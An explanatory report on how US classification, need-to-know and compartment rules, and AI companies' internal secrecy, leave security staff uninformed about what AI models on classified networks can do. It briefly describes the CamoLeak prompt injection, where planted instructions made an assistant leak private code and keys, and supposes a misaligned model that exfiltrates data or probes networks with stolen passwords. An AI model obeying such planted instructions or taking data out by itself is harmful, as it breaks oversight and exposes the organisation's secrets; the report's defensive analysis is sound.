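# Need-to-know rules around powerful AI: what security staff are not told about the systems they protect

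## How classification and need-to-know work, and where AI now runs under them

Need-to-know is the rule that a person receives information only if their duties require it. Armies and intelligence agencies have long used it because they believe a secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. The rule now also applies to much of advanced AI. The US Defense Department has commercial AI models on its classified networks, and the companies that build such models keep their strongest unreleased ones secret even from most of their own staff.

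In both settings, security staff guard the building, watch the network for intruders and respond when something breaks. Their duties do not obviously require them to know what the AI system can do, so they may never find out. This is often harmless, but an analyst who sees the model's account probing other computers may mistake the traffic for a software fault if nobody has told her that the model is good at breaking into computers.

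### One analyst and four gates

Suppose the analyst monitors a classified Defense Department network for signs of intrusion. A new model has gone live on the network, and she would like to read the report on what it did in testing.

She first needs a clearance, an official finding that the government may trust her with information up to a given level. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), defines the levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they could reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect exceptionally grave damage. If they have significant doubt about the level, they use the lower one. The order appears to be still in force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* treated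 it as the governing text in September 2026, and no later order appears to have amended or replaced it.

Suppose the analyst's agency has investigated her and found her eligible for Top Secret. The test report is marked only Secret, so someone new to classified work would expect her to be allowed to read it.

Her clearance is a level higher than the report requires, but she can still be refused access if she has no need to know what it contains. Under Obama's order, access requires a favourable finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. Her clearance satisfies only the first requirement. A separate executive order, *Access to Classified Information*, also bars any employee who lacks either eligibility or need-to-know. In practice, the person who holds the report decides whether she needs it. He checks her identity and clearance, then asks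 which of her tasks requires the report. She answers that she watches the network the model runs on. He declines because she can do that with the alerts she already receives, though nobody has questioned her loyalty.

He probably did not have to refuse. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires specific classified information "to perform or assist in" a lawful governmental function, and defending a network surely assists in one. The order requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the conditions, but also to have procedures that prevent unnecessary access. The outcome depends on one person's view of what her job involves, even though he may never have done that job.

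Suppose she persuades him, but the report has an annex that is held in a compartment. A compartment is a body of information that only people on its own list may see, whatever clearance others hold. Intelligence agencies use compartments mainly to protect their sources and methods, and they call the contents sensitive compartmented information. To pass this third check, she needs a sponsor who will argue that her work requires the annex. A security officer then "reads her in", which means he briefs her on what the compartment covers, has her sign a further agreement and adds her name to the list. When she changes jobs, he removes her name, but she keeps her clearance.

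Finally, she may open the annex only in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a room or building the government has accredited for handling such material. She leaves her phone in a locker outside, passes through a controlled door and works on machines that connect only to networks at the right classification level. A SCIF can house several compartments, so she may sit near people who cannot discuss their work with her. A guard or repairman who is on none of the access lists may come in with an escort once the occupants have cleared their desks and screens.

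These requirements have one exception. An agency head or a designee may authorise disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The official must keep the disclosure small and report it promptly to the office the information came from, and the information stays classified. The exception helps only if someone with access has noticed the emergency and knows whom to call.

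### Special access programmes

A special access programme is a classified programme with stricter access controls than its classification level requires. Under Obama's order, only these officials may create one without the President's authorisation: the heads of four departments (Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State), the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, and the chief deputy of any of these six. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for access would not protect it. They must also keep such programmes to an absolute minimum, keep the number of people with access reasonably small, and review each programme every year.

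The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that monitors the whole classification system, has a right of access to these programmes. But an agency head may limit that access to the office's director and one colleague or, for the most sensitive programmes, to the director alone.

The Pentagon distinguishes three grades of special access programme. The government admits that an acknowledged programme exists but keeps its details classified. The existence of an unacknowledged programme is secret from everyone who has not been given access to it. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one for which the Secretary of Defense has also waived the usual written reports to Congress, informing only the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee.

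An unacknowledged programme leaves the analyst in a worse position than any of her four gates did. When the holder refused her the test report, she at least knew the report existed and could ask her manager to press the case. She cannot ask for access to a programme she has never heard of. If a model runs inside one, on hardware she monitors, she will be briefed only if somebody inside thinks of her and decides that her work requires it.

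### Who applies the markings

Very few people can make the initial decision to classify information. The order calls this original classification and reserves it for the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority. Everyone else classifies derivatively, by copying markings from existing documents or following a classification guide, which lists the elements of a subject that are classified and at what level. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, the oversight office counted 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes. The office then stopped reporting the totals because the agencies' data were so poor.

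Whoever writes the classification guide for an AI system decides in advance most of what anyone may later tell the analyst. If the entry reads "capabilities of the model: Secret", people will mark documents about those capabilities Secret without asking whether the people who watch the network should see some of the contents.

The Pentagon thinks the system works badly. ExecutiveGov reports that in a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for trapping data in "stovepipes". He ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools, with a first limited version due within 180 days. An Air Force notice in August had described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. By late November the department was rolling out a new system for handling classified material, according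 to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). More accurate marking would help the analyst a little, since fewer documents would be classified at the wrong level, but it would not change the need-to-know test.

### What a government may not classify

Under Obama's order, the US government can classify information only if it owns or controls the information, produced it, or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. One category covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" relating to national security, which fits an AI model's test results well. But if a company trains a model with its own money and tests it on its own computers, the results normally belong to the company, and no official can classify them, however alarming they are.

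The main exception is nuclear information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts under its own secrecy regime, separate from the executive order. The government has long read the act as covering nuclear weapon design no matter who works it out. A private model that produced real weapon-design information could therefore create a legally protected secret without any government involvement.

Otherwise, a private laboratory's secrecy usually rests on trade-secret law and contracts, such as the nondisclosure agreements its employees sign. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors lack it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sharing a secret with a guard who has signed a nondisclosure agreement does not normally forfeit that protection. So a company that withholds information about its own model from its security staff has generally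 chosen to do so, and could quickly change that policy.

Once a company takes on a classified contract, it needs a government clearance for its premises, and the employees who handle the classified material need personal clearances. The contract specifies which information is classified. A leak that would previously have risked dismissal and a lawsuit can now lead to prosecution under the espionage laws. If an employee produces something she believes should be classified but has no authority to classify it, she must protect it as if it were classified and pass it on for a decision, which the responsible agency must make within 30 days. The company can also no longer decide by itself whom to tell, so its head of security may need the customer's permission to brief the night shift on what the model can do.

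Privately owned models that the government reviews are an awkward case in between. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that sets up voluntary government review of advanced models for cybersecurity risk. Agencies are to create a classified benchmarking process to determine which models meet the threshold for review, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The model stays private property, but the government produces the findings about it, so officials can classify them. The people who guard the model at the company could then lack the clearance to read the best available account of what it can do.

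### Where the models run

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (President Trump gave the department the name "War Department" by executive order in 2025, but an official change would take an act of Congress.) SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes the Grok models, while Microsoft and Amazon Web Services matter to the Pentagon mainly as suppliers of infrastructure. Reflection is a start-up backed by NVIDIA that had not yet released a model to the public when the deal was announced.

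The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains that Level 6 is the department's term for networks that handle Secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The report also gives reasons for caution about the announcement, because only some of the eight firms were on contract in May, others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available.

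The terms of the contracts are also unclear. In a July letter to the Secretary of Defense, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained that the department had disclosed nothing of substance beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and she asked for the full text of all eight contracts. Those contracts would contain any clause on what a company must tell the department's security staff about its model.

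By September some of the models were in daily use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a briefing by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He estimated that about 90% of classified work had already moved from Anthropic's Claude to other models, with the rest to follow by the end of the month. Claude had been running on classified networks inside Maven, a military software system from Palantir, until the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) covers the exclusion, which was still in litigation in November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Michael said Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. His 90% figure is a spoken estimate from one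 side of a lawsuit, so it is best treated as rough.

GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, is unclassified and separate from these networks. Its models are approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive data below the classified levels (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). More than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used the platform by May. The large usage figures in Pentagon announcements are for GenAI.mil, so they don't measure how many people work near a model on a Secret or Top Secret network.

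The other setting is internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of an AI system before release or without one. The company decides who has access, and outsiders often learn of a model only when the company chooses to announce it. In May 2026, for example, the public could not yet use Anthropic's Mythos, which had a reputation for significant cyberwarfare capabilities, but Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using it. The June order would make such gaps routine. Under its voluntary framework, Federal News Network reports, developers give the government access to a leading model 30 days before they release it to any other organisation. During that month, only some government evaluators and the employees the developer has given access know what the model can do.

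### The people who protect the system

"Security staff" covers several jobs, and they meet an AI system in different ways.

Guards check badges, log visitors, patrol and answer door alarms. They may walk past the machines every night without touching one. Security-operations analysts review alerts from software that records logins, file transfers and network connections. They close most alerts as harmless and pass a few on to incident responders, who cut machines off from the network, preserve the logs, work out what happened and decide when it is safe to reconnect.

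A facility security officer runs the security programme at a contractor's site and spends much of the day on clearance paperwork, visit requests, training and reports to the government. Insider-threat staff compare badge records, downloads and reports from managers to look for employees who may steal, leak or sabotage. Their methods were developed for human employees and are poorly suited to an AI agent with its own account and wide permissions.

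Technical staff on classified networks also answer to a body above their own agency. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for all such networks. The director of the National Security Agency may recommend responses to an incident and issue emergency directives. An analyst could therefore get an urgent instruction about a system without ever having been told what it can do.

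### Four kinds of information about an AI system

Arguments over whether to "tell security about the model" tend to go wrong because people mean different things by the phrase. It can refer to four kinds of information, which the table shows for an imaginary model on a Secret network.

| Kind | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How it was built | Training data, methods, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) | The training recipe, and the file that holds the weights |
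| What it can do (capability information) | Skills, limits, test results | It finds unknown flaws in common server software and writes working attacks |
| What danger it poses to those around it (hazard information) | The part of capability information a person needs in order to recognise danger and respond | It can use passwords it comes across; treat unexpected connections from its machines as an intrusion and cut the link first |
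| What it is used for | Missions, customers, targets | It sorts satellite images for a particular command |

A competitor or a foreign intelligence service would most want the weights and the recipe, and the analyst can do her job without either. She can also mostly manage without knowing the mission, though some idea of normal use helps her tell a strange request from a routine one. But she can't replace the information in the third row with general competence, because no amount of experience with human intruders will teach her that this particular model reuses passwords.

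Information about a model's hazards is part of the information about its capabilities, so a guide that classifies the capabilities as a block also classifies any warning about the hazards. The order partly remedies this. It requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not and, whenever practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum or prepare a version at the lowest level possible. A two-line warning could therefore carry a lower marking than the test report behind it, if the warning reveals less and someone writes it.

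## Deciding what to keep secret and drawing the compartments

In government, the official who writes the classification guide decides which facts about a model are secret and who may learn them. In a company, the head of security, a research director or both may decide. They make most of these decisions before anything has gone wrong, so they have to guess who will need the information when something does.

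The work goes in six steps:

1. Name the asset, meaning the particular facts, files or skills to protect.
2. Name the adversary who wants it, and what that adversary can do.
3. Set the boundaries between one body of secret information and the next.
4. List who may cross each boundary, and who must approve it.
5. Enforce the boundaries with software, locks and contracts.
6. Review them, and remove those that no longer do any good.

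*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, works through most of these steps for an AI company. It describes what it would take to protect a secret from a given adversary, but leaves each company to decide what to keep secret.

### Naming the asset and the adversary

The asset in their report is the "algorithmic insight", a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model, but if he steals an algorithmic insight and has the chips and engineers to use it, he can improve every model he trains afterwards.

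Insights are hard to guard because they are often short and are spread across code, chat messages, slides and people's heads, whereas a company can keep its model weights on a few servers. Experts at the team's workshop pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Security staff don't need to know how a model was built, so a company could keep that secret and still tell them what the model can do. But if the company defines the secret too broadly, as "everything about the new model", it also keeps security staff from learning about the model's skill at breaking into computers.

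For the second step, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort adversaries into five classes by how many people and how much time and money they have, and match each class with a security level. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3.

| Level | Adversary | Rough means | How the company separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | It doesn't, beyond ordinary logins |
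| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Informal need-to-know |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with access | Codewords, access lists, monitored transfers |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
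| 5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The report says that levels 1 to 4 should "likely" stop most of the attacks they are meant for, but it says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of level 5.

The report lists 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories that run from stolen passwords to military takeover. Thirty-eight come from an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. The team added six, and five of those work because a person can overhear an insight, remember it or read it off a screen. A spy might draw an employee into an innocent-seeming conversation, approach a former employee, look over someone's shoulder, watch through a window or bug a meeting room. The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later leaks the insight itself. Looking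 over shoulders works better than one might expect: the report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers picked up sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts. (3M, which sells privacy screens, paid for the experiment.)

The experts worried most about people, especially employees who let things slip at conferences and parties. *How useful is the information you get*, by Buck and Anders, gives this worry some support. Buck, an AI-safety researcher outside the big companies who knows many people inside them, says that company researchers occasionally tell him things, unprompted, that look like leaks of important commercial secrets.

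The final list of 44 from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leaves out one possible adversary, a misaligned AI system that takes data out by itself, although they had a category for it when they sorted their workshop notes. They do warn that outsiders could turn AI tools against a company. But if a company's models can operate computers, the model itself belongs in step two. Listing it there also changes step four, because the people who watch for that adversary need to know what it can do.

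### Three leaks that compartments might have limited

The main reason for compartments is that a single insider can give away so much. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own work required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, won an exception that let his scientists discuss one another's problems at a regular colloquium. Tighter compartments would have limited what Fuchs could pass on, but he would still have known the central secret, because he was helping to work out how to make the plutonium implode.

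The Manning leak is a stronger example. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables from embassies around the world, as well as hundreds of thousands of battlefield reports. She didn't need most of those cables for her work on Iraqi militias. She could read them because they were in a database on a shared Secret network, where a clearance and a login were enough. A need-to-know check on that database would have stopped most of the cable leak without hindering her work much.

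In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computers for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. The agency responded by requiring a second person for some administrator tasks. Administrators need wide permissions to keep systems running, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. Security staff often hold similar permissions, so an AI company could easily end up with an incident responder who can copy the secret files but has never been briefed on what the model does.

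Compartments work best against people who browse outside their own jobs, and much less well against someone whose job requires knowing the secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a planted employee remains difficult to detect even at level 4. Compartments would limit him to one area of research.

### Setting the boundaries

Their report offers five sample boundaries and says that companies may reasonably choose others. A company might separate:

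- new model designs from methods of processing training data
- methods of running models efficiently from the details of the machines that run them
- research prototypes from production systems
- what its systems can do now from where its research is going
- innovations useful for AI in general from those specific to potentially dangerous capabilities

The last boundary has a sound motive. Some techniques might let people without expertise do serious harm, and the company should keep those from spreading even if a competitor would gain nothing from them. But this boundary puts the facts that a guard or analyst most needs close to the most heavily guarded secrets. Suppose a team finds a training method that makes a model much better at attacking networks. The method belongs inside the compartment, but the network's defenders need to know that a model trained this way is now running on the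 company's own machines and can attack the network it sits on. Whoever draws the boundary has to separate the two, because nobody outside it will know enough to ask whether such a model is running.

### Dr Chen's request, level by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues invent a company called FrontierOrg to show what the boundaries would be like in practice. One of its teams has found a training recipe that reaches a given level of capability with far less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, who chooses training data on another team, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix so that her team can decide what to collect next.

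With no protection, she messages a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. Nobody has logged who saw it or how many copies exist, and a thief could steal it through any one of those people's accounts.

At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, and staff must log in properly. Dr Chen opens the training team's repository and reads the full recipe. Any other employee could do the same, so one stolen password would still expose everything.

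At level 2, only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the repository. Dr Chen asks her manager for access, and her manager asks the training team's lead. The lead decides that she doesn't need the recipe and sends a summary of how its efficiency varies with the data. Whether she gets access depends entirely on the managers' judgement. Even this restriction greatly reduces what a thief could get from her account, which is now only her own team's material and the summary.

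At Level 3, the arrangement becomes formal. The training team's compartment is now called ALPINE and Dr Chen's is called SUMMIT, and each has its own access list and nondisclosure agreement. The owner of ALPINE authorises a transfer, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel with a tag showing its source. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

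The story doesn't describe what happens to that alert, but it would presumably go to a security analyst. The report says that a codeword's meaning is itself sensitive and that only authorised people should learn it. The analyst may therefore have to judge whether a transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT is suspicious without knowing what either name stands for.

At level 4, two ALPINE staff must approve the request. The company encrypts each compartment with separate keys, so someone with full control of SUMMIT's servers would still learn nothing about ALPINE. A special machine decrypts the summary and encrypts it again for SUMMIT. Dr Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The operating system tags any document she writes from that copy, to restrict where she can send the new document too.

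By level 5, she does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who may see the routing details but not the technical content. Inside ALPINE's separate building, two researchers write the summary and a security officer checks it. Staff carry it on removable media to a handover point, with two people required to be present, and then wipe the media. No network connects the two compartments, and for the most sensitive work nobody may belong to both.

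From level 2 onwards, Dr Chen gets roughly the same answer, but each further level delays it and leaves less for a thief to find. That seems reasonable when a researcher is planning next month's data collection, but it is much less attractive for someone handling an intrusion. At level 5, according to the report, strict constraints allow no exceptions "even if systems are down". By contrast, the government's classification rules let an agency head authorise emergency disclosure when lives are at risk.

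### How far to trust the five levels

The levels rest on expert judgement, informed by a search of the literature and past cases. Twenty people took part in the main workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten separately in their own time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also interviewed eight experts. Most participants came from security engineering, security leadership, hardware security or human intelligence. One participant was listed under AI research and one under AI safety.

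Experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well the defences worked, and the team used the gaps to set the levels. Nobody tested the resulting systems against real attackers. The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but they aren't there, so outsiders can't check how much the experts agreed on a particular attack.

They did agree broadly on levels 1 and 2, on the danger from insiders and on the need for compartments, but they argued about cost. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against a hostile state. On the measures that would slow research most, both sides accepted that the threat was real and the security expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets justified it. A company can decide that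 only for particular secrets, which is one reason to identify what it is protecting before choosing a security level.

The objections in this dispute concern productivity, collaboration and company culture. The report's discussion of compartments does not cover their effect on safety staff, whether these are researchers testing a model for dangerous behaviour or responders who have to contain it. The closest measures are protection for employees who report security concerns, at level 2, and independent assessors for each compartment, at level 4. The assessors check whether someone could break through the boundary, but nobody is assigned to check whether it hides a danger from the people outside it. The omission is understandable in a report about theft, but a company that adopted the levels unchanged would have to add that second check itself.

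### "Information tenting" at OpenAI

At least one company was using compartments of this kind before the report came out. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, described a practice there called tenting. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), OpenAI limited information about each project to people who had been briefed on it and admitted to it, and kept code, data and conversations separate between teams. It had done this for o1, an early reasoning model. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, adds that the policy limited who could discuss projects in shared spaces. OpenAI also put fingerprint scanners on some doors and kept some systems offline.

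OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said in reply that it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any specific breach. All four accounts rely on the same newspaper report, so they do not corroborate one another.

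On this description, the tents were roughly at level 3, with a few measures from level 4. One insider told the Financial Times that at first "you either had everything or nothing", but that later more people were given access to the things they needed and kept out of the rest. An all-or-nothing tent is especially bad for security staff. To warn an analyst that a new model was good at finding software flaws, the company would also have had to give her access to the code and the research plans, which it would have had good reason to refuse.

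OpenAI seems to have kept o1's main secret, the model's abilities, by compartmenting the project. Buck and Anders estimate that it did so for about ten months, from at least November 2023 until the model's release in September 2024, although the project's early name, Q*, reached the press at the start of that period.

Later evidence about the companies' internal practices is sparser. In a security statement for its partnerships with governments, OpenAI lists insider threats among the risks it spends money on. Writing after Anthropic had announced Mythos, Buck and Anders said that AI companies have "some compartmentalization". They guessed that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. If they are right, most researchers face fairly weak restrictions on what they can learn. Their guess is weak evidence about what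 the night shift in the security operations room learns, because those staff are not technical employees in the sense Buck and Anders mean.

### People nobody thought to list

Need-to-know assumes that the officials who write an access list can predict who will need the information. In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission described this assumption as a basic weakness of the system.

The Commission found that in January 2000 the National Security Agency held information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. Other agencies could have had it if they had asked, but none did. The CIA learned that month that another future hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa, and by March it knew that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get the two men onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. The Commission also blamed incentives, because officials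 risked punishment for sharing too much and could expect little reward for sharing well.

Compartments caused only part of that failure. FBI staff also misunderstood the legal limits on passing intelligence to criminal investigators, and changing the access lists would not have fixed that. The Commission's remedy also had a drawback. After 2001, agencies put much more information on shared networks, including the diplomatic cables that Manning later copied.

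In both the Manning leak and the failure to find the hijackers, access did not match need. Manning had thousands of cables that were no use to her, while the FBI lacked a few facts it badly needed. The Commission proposed that agencies write each report first in the most shareable form that is still meaningful, and hold the sources and methods separately. Readers could then ask for more, and the system would record each request. Dr Chen's summary follows the same principle and is also a possible model for briefing security staff.

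But Dr Chen knew that the recipe existed and what she wanted to find out about it. An analyst who has never heard of a model's ability to steal passwords won't ask for a summary of it, so the compartment's owner has to offer her one. A sensible access list therefore includes both the researchers who need the secret for their work and the roles that will have to act if the model does something dangerous, with a note of what each role should receive. It lists roles as well as names because the responder on duty during an incident may have joined only last week.

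### When AI tools cross the boundaries

Enforcement used to mean controlling which people could open which files. An AI assistant complicates this because it reads files on people's behalf and can carry information across a compartment boundary in three ways.

The simplest is retrieval, in which an assistant searches a collection of documents, copies the relevant passages into its working text and writes an answer from them. If it searches under its own account, which can read everything, it may show a user passages she isn't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as a risk of coding assistants with access to a company's whole codebase. Dr Chen could ask such an assistant to speed up a script and get back a few lines of ALPINE's recipe, without either of them doing anything unusual. Attackers can also cause such leaks. The report cites CamoLeak, a flaw that researchers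 demonstrated in 2025, in which planted instructions made GitHub Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from private repositories.

Training is harder to control. A model trained on secret documents stores what it learned across its weights, mixed with everything else, and the right question may bring some of it out. There is no separate file to attach an access list to. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company. If every analyst's assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets, he says, "compartmentalization goes out the window". An analyst assigned to Iraq could ask it for the names of agents in Asia.

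The third way involves no forbidden document. MeriTalk reports that at a conference in November 2026, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical military assistant with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. The military has properly protected each source. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the assistant produces a list of the force's weak points that is more sensitive than anything it read. Lee sells security products, but governments have long recognised this problem. President Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that the items alone do not. An assistant can now make such compilations all day without an official looking at them.

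Several remedies are available, and none deals with all three.

| Remedy | Retrieval | Training | Inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the assistant search only what its user may read | Stops the leak if the lists are right | No help if the model has already learned the secrets | No help | Someone must keep every list current |
| Run a separate model for each compartment | Stops it, if the model can search only there | Keeps the secrets inside, if every user may see all the training data | Limits it to one compartment's facts | Many models, and no useful connections between compartments |
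| Tag documents and carry the tags into answers | Can block a leaked passage before it travels further | No help, because nobody can tell which documents shaped an answer | Marks the answer no higher than its most sensitive source | Harmless work picks up restrictions |
| Have a person check answers before they cross a boundary | Catches some | Catches some | Can mark the answer higher than its sources | Slow, and the checker must know both sides |

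Firms are already selling the first remedy to the Pentagon. As German explains it, the Iraq analyst's agency puts the documents for her job in a secure library. When she asks a question, the system searches that library and sends the relevant passages to a commercial model on secure servers, which writes the answer. The system is often set to delete the exchange afterwards. She can't get at secrets about China because her library holds none and the model never trained on any. Most of the people who vouch for this approach in the article have a commercial interest in it, but the reasoning is sound as far as retrieval and training go. It wouldn't help in Lee's example, where the user is allowed to see every source.

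For most organisations, the best starting point is probably to keep secrets out of the model's training data and limit its searches to what the user is allowed to see. An organisation that must train on secrets should keep the model in the same compartment as that data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a version of this rule from level 2 upwards, with models trained on sensitive insights kept inside the same security boundary as the insights. At level 4 they also ban coding assistants that send data to outside companies. The ban protects a company from its suppliers, but an assistant running on the company's own machines can still leak secrets from one team to another.

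Human checking is the only remedy in the table that can catch an inference more sensitive than its sources. The checker has to know the contents of both ALPINE and SUMMIT to judge whether an answer drawn from the two reveals too much. Level 5, which has the strictest compartments, forbids anyone to have access to both, so an organisation at that level should not let an assistant combine them.

### Reviewing the boundaries

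*Secrecy System to Undergo “Thoughtful Scrutiny”*, from the Federation of American Scientists, observes that guidance on what to classify often stays the same even as threats change, information leaks and officials declassify documents. The federal government therefore orders agencies to review their classification guides periodically. The first such review appears to have helped bring new original classification decisions to a record low in 2014, which is encouraging, although original decisions are a tiny share of all classification decisions.

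Reviews matter more as compartments become more restrictive. A polemical *Full Classification Report* (2023) blamed excessive secrecy in special access programmes for harming national security, inflating budgets and slowing innovation, and said that senior Pentagon officials and close allies had complained. The Pentagon accepted part of this criticism for its space programmes. In late 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a memo to move some of them out of special access, in many cases down to ordinary Top Secret. ExecutiveGov's *John Plumb on DOD’s Classification Memo for Secret Space Programs* quotes the responsible official as saying that the memo replaced a document with roots going back 20 years. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon changes classification policy for space programs* (2024) reports that the old policy had inhibited collaboration and that the new memo is itself classified.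 The change can be large for someone in the analyst's position, because she can at least ask about an ordinary Top Secret programme.

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided classification tools in a memo of 5 October 2026, warning that the old procedures were endangering the Pentagon's ability to achieve its mission. ExecutiveGov reports that if the pilot succeeds, the tools will become the department's single digital reference for all original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now make with outdated programs.

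The tools will need guides that software can read. In 2022, the Department of Defense had 1,591 electronic classification guides, but only 202 were machine-readable, according to its *DoD FY 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review*. A single reference should make markings more consistent, but the software would also apply a bad entry every time, such as one that marks everything a model can do as Secret.

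So people still have to decide what the entries should say. ARLIS (2024), a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies, took this view in a presentation on declassification software, arguing that technology could help reviewers but that declassification must remain a human job.

Staff can also challenge a classification between reviews, using a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under Obama's order, challenges are expected to come from authorised holders of the information. An ALPINE researcher could therefore challenge the marking on a warning about her own model, but she already knows about the danger and has little reason to. The analyst does have a reason, but she has never seen the document. Whoever runs the review therefore has to ask the analyst which alerts she could not interpret, then check whether the explanation was held in a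 compartment.

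## What guards and other security staff are told under present rules

US rules on guarding secret work specify in detail who needs a clearance, how fast guards must respond to an alarm and how long they must stay, but they contain very little about what guards should know about what they are protecting. This was reasonable when guards protected a safe full of paper, because paper can't do anything to them. It is harder to justify when they protect a model that can log in to other computers and write messages to staff.

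Most of the rules on what security staff are told come from three sources: the intelligence agencies' standards for SCIFs, the regulation for contractors that hold classified material, and the Pentagon's manual for special access programmes.

### An alarm at a SCIF

The basic standard is the Intelligence Community's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). The details are in a longer set of specifications. Version 1.5.1, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, seems to be the one in force. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) reports that the intelligence director's office updated the parent directive in 2025, and it highlights changes concerning radio and electromagnetic threats. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, says that version 1.5.1 still applied after a memo of May 2026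 and that a revision is coming, so the guard rules below could change.

The last person to leave a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) arms the alarm. If a sensor trips, the signal goes to a monitoring station. Operators there must be eligible for a Secret clearance, even though the room may hold Top Secret compartmented information. They are trained in the "system theory and operation" of the alarm. They treat the signal as a break-in until someone shows otherwise, and a response force goes to the site.

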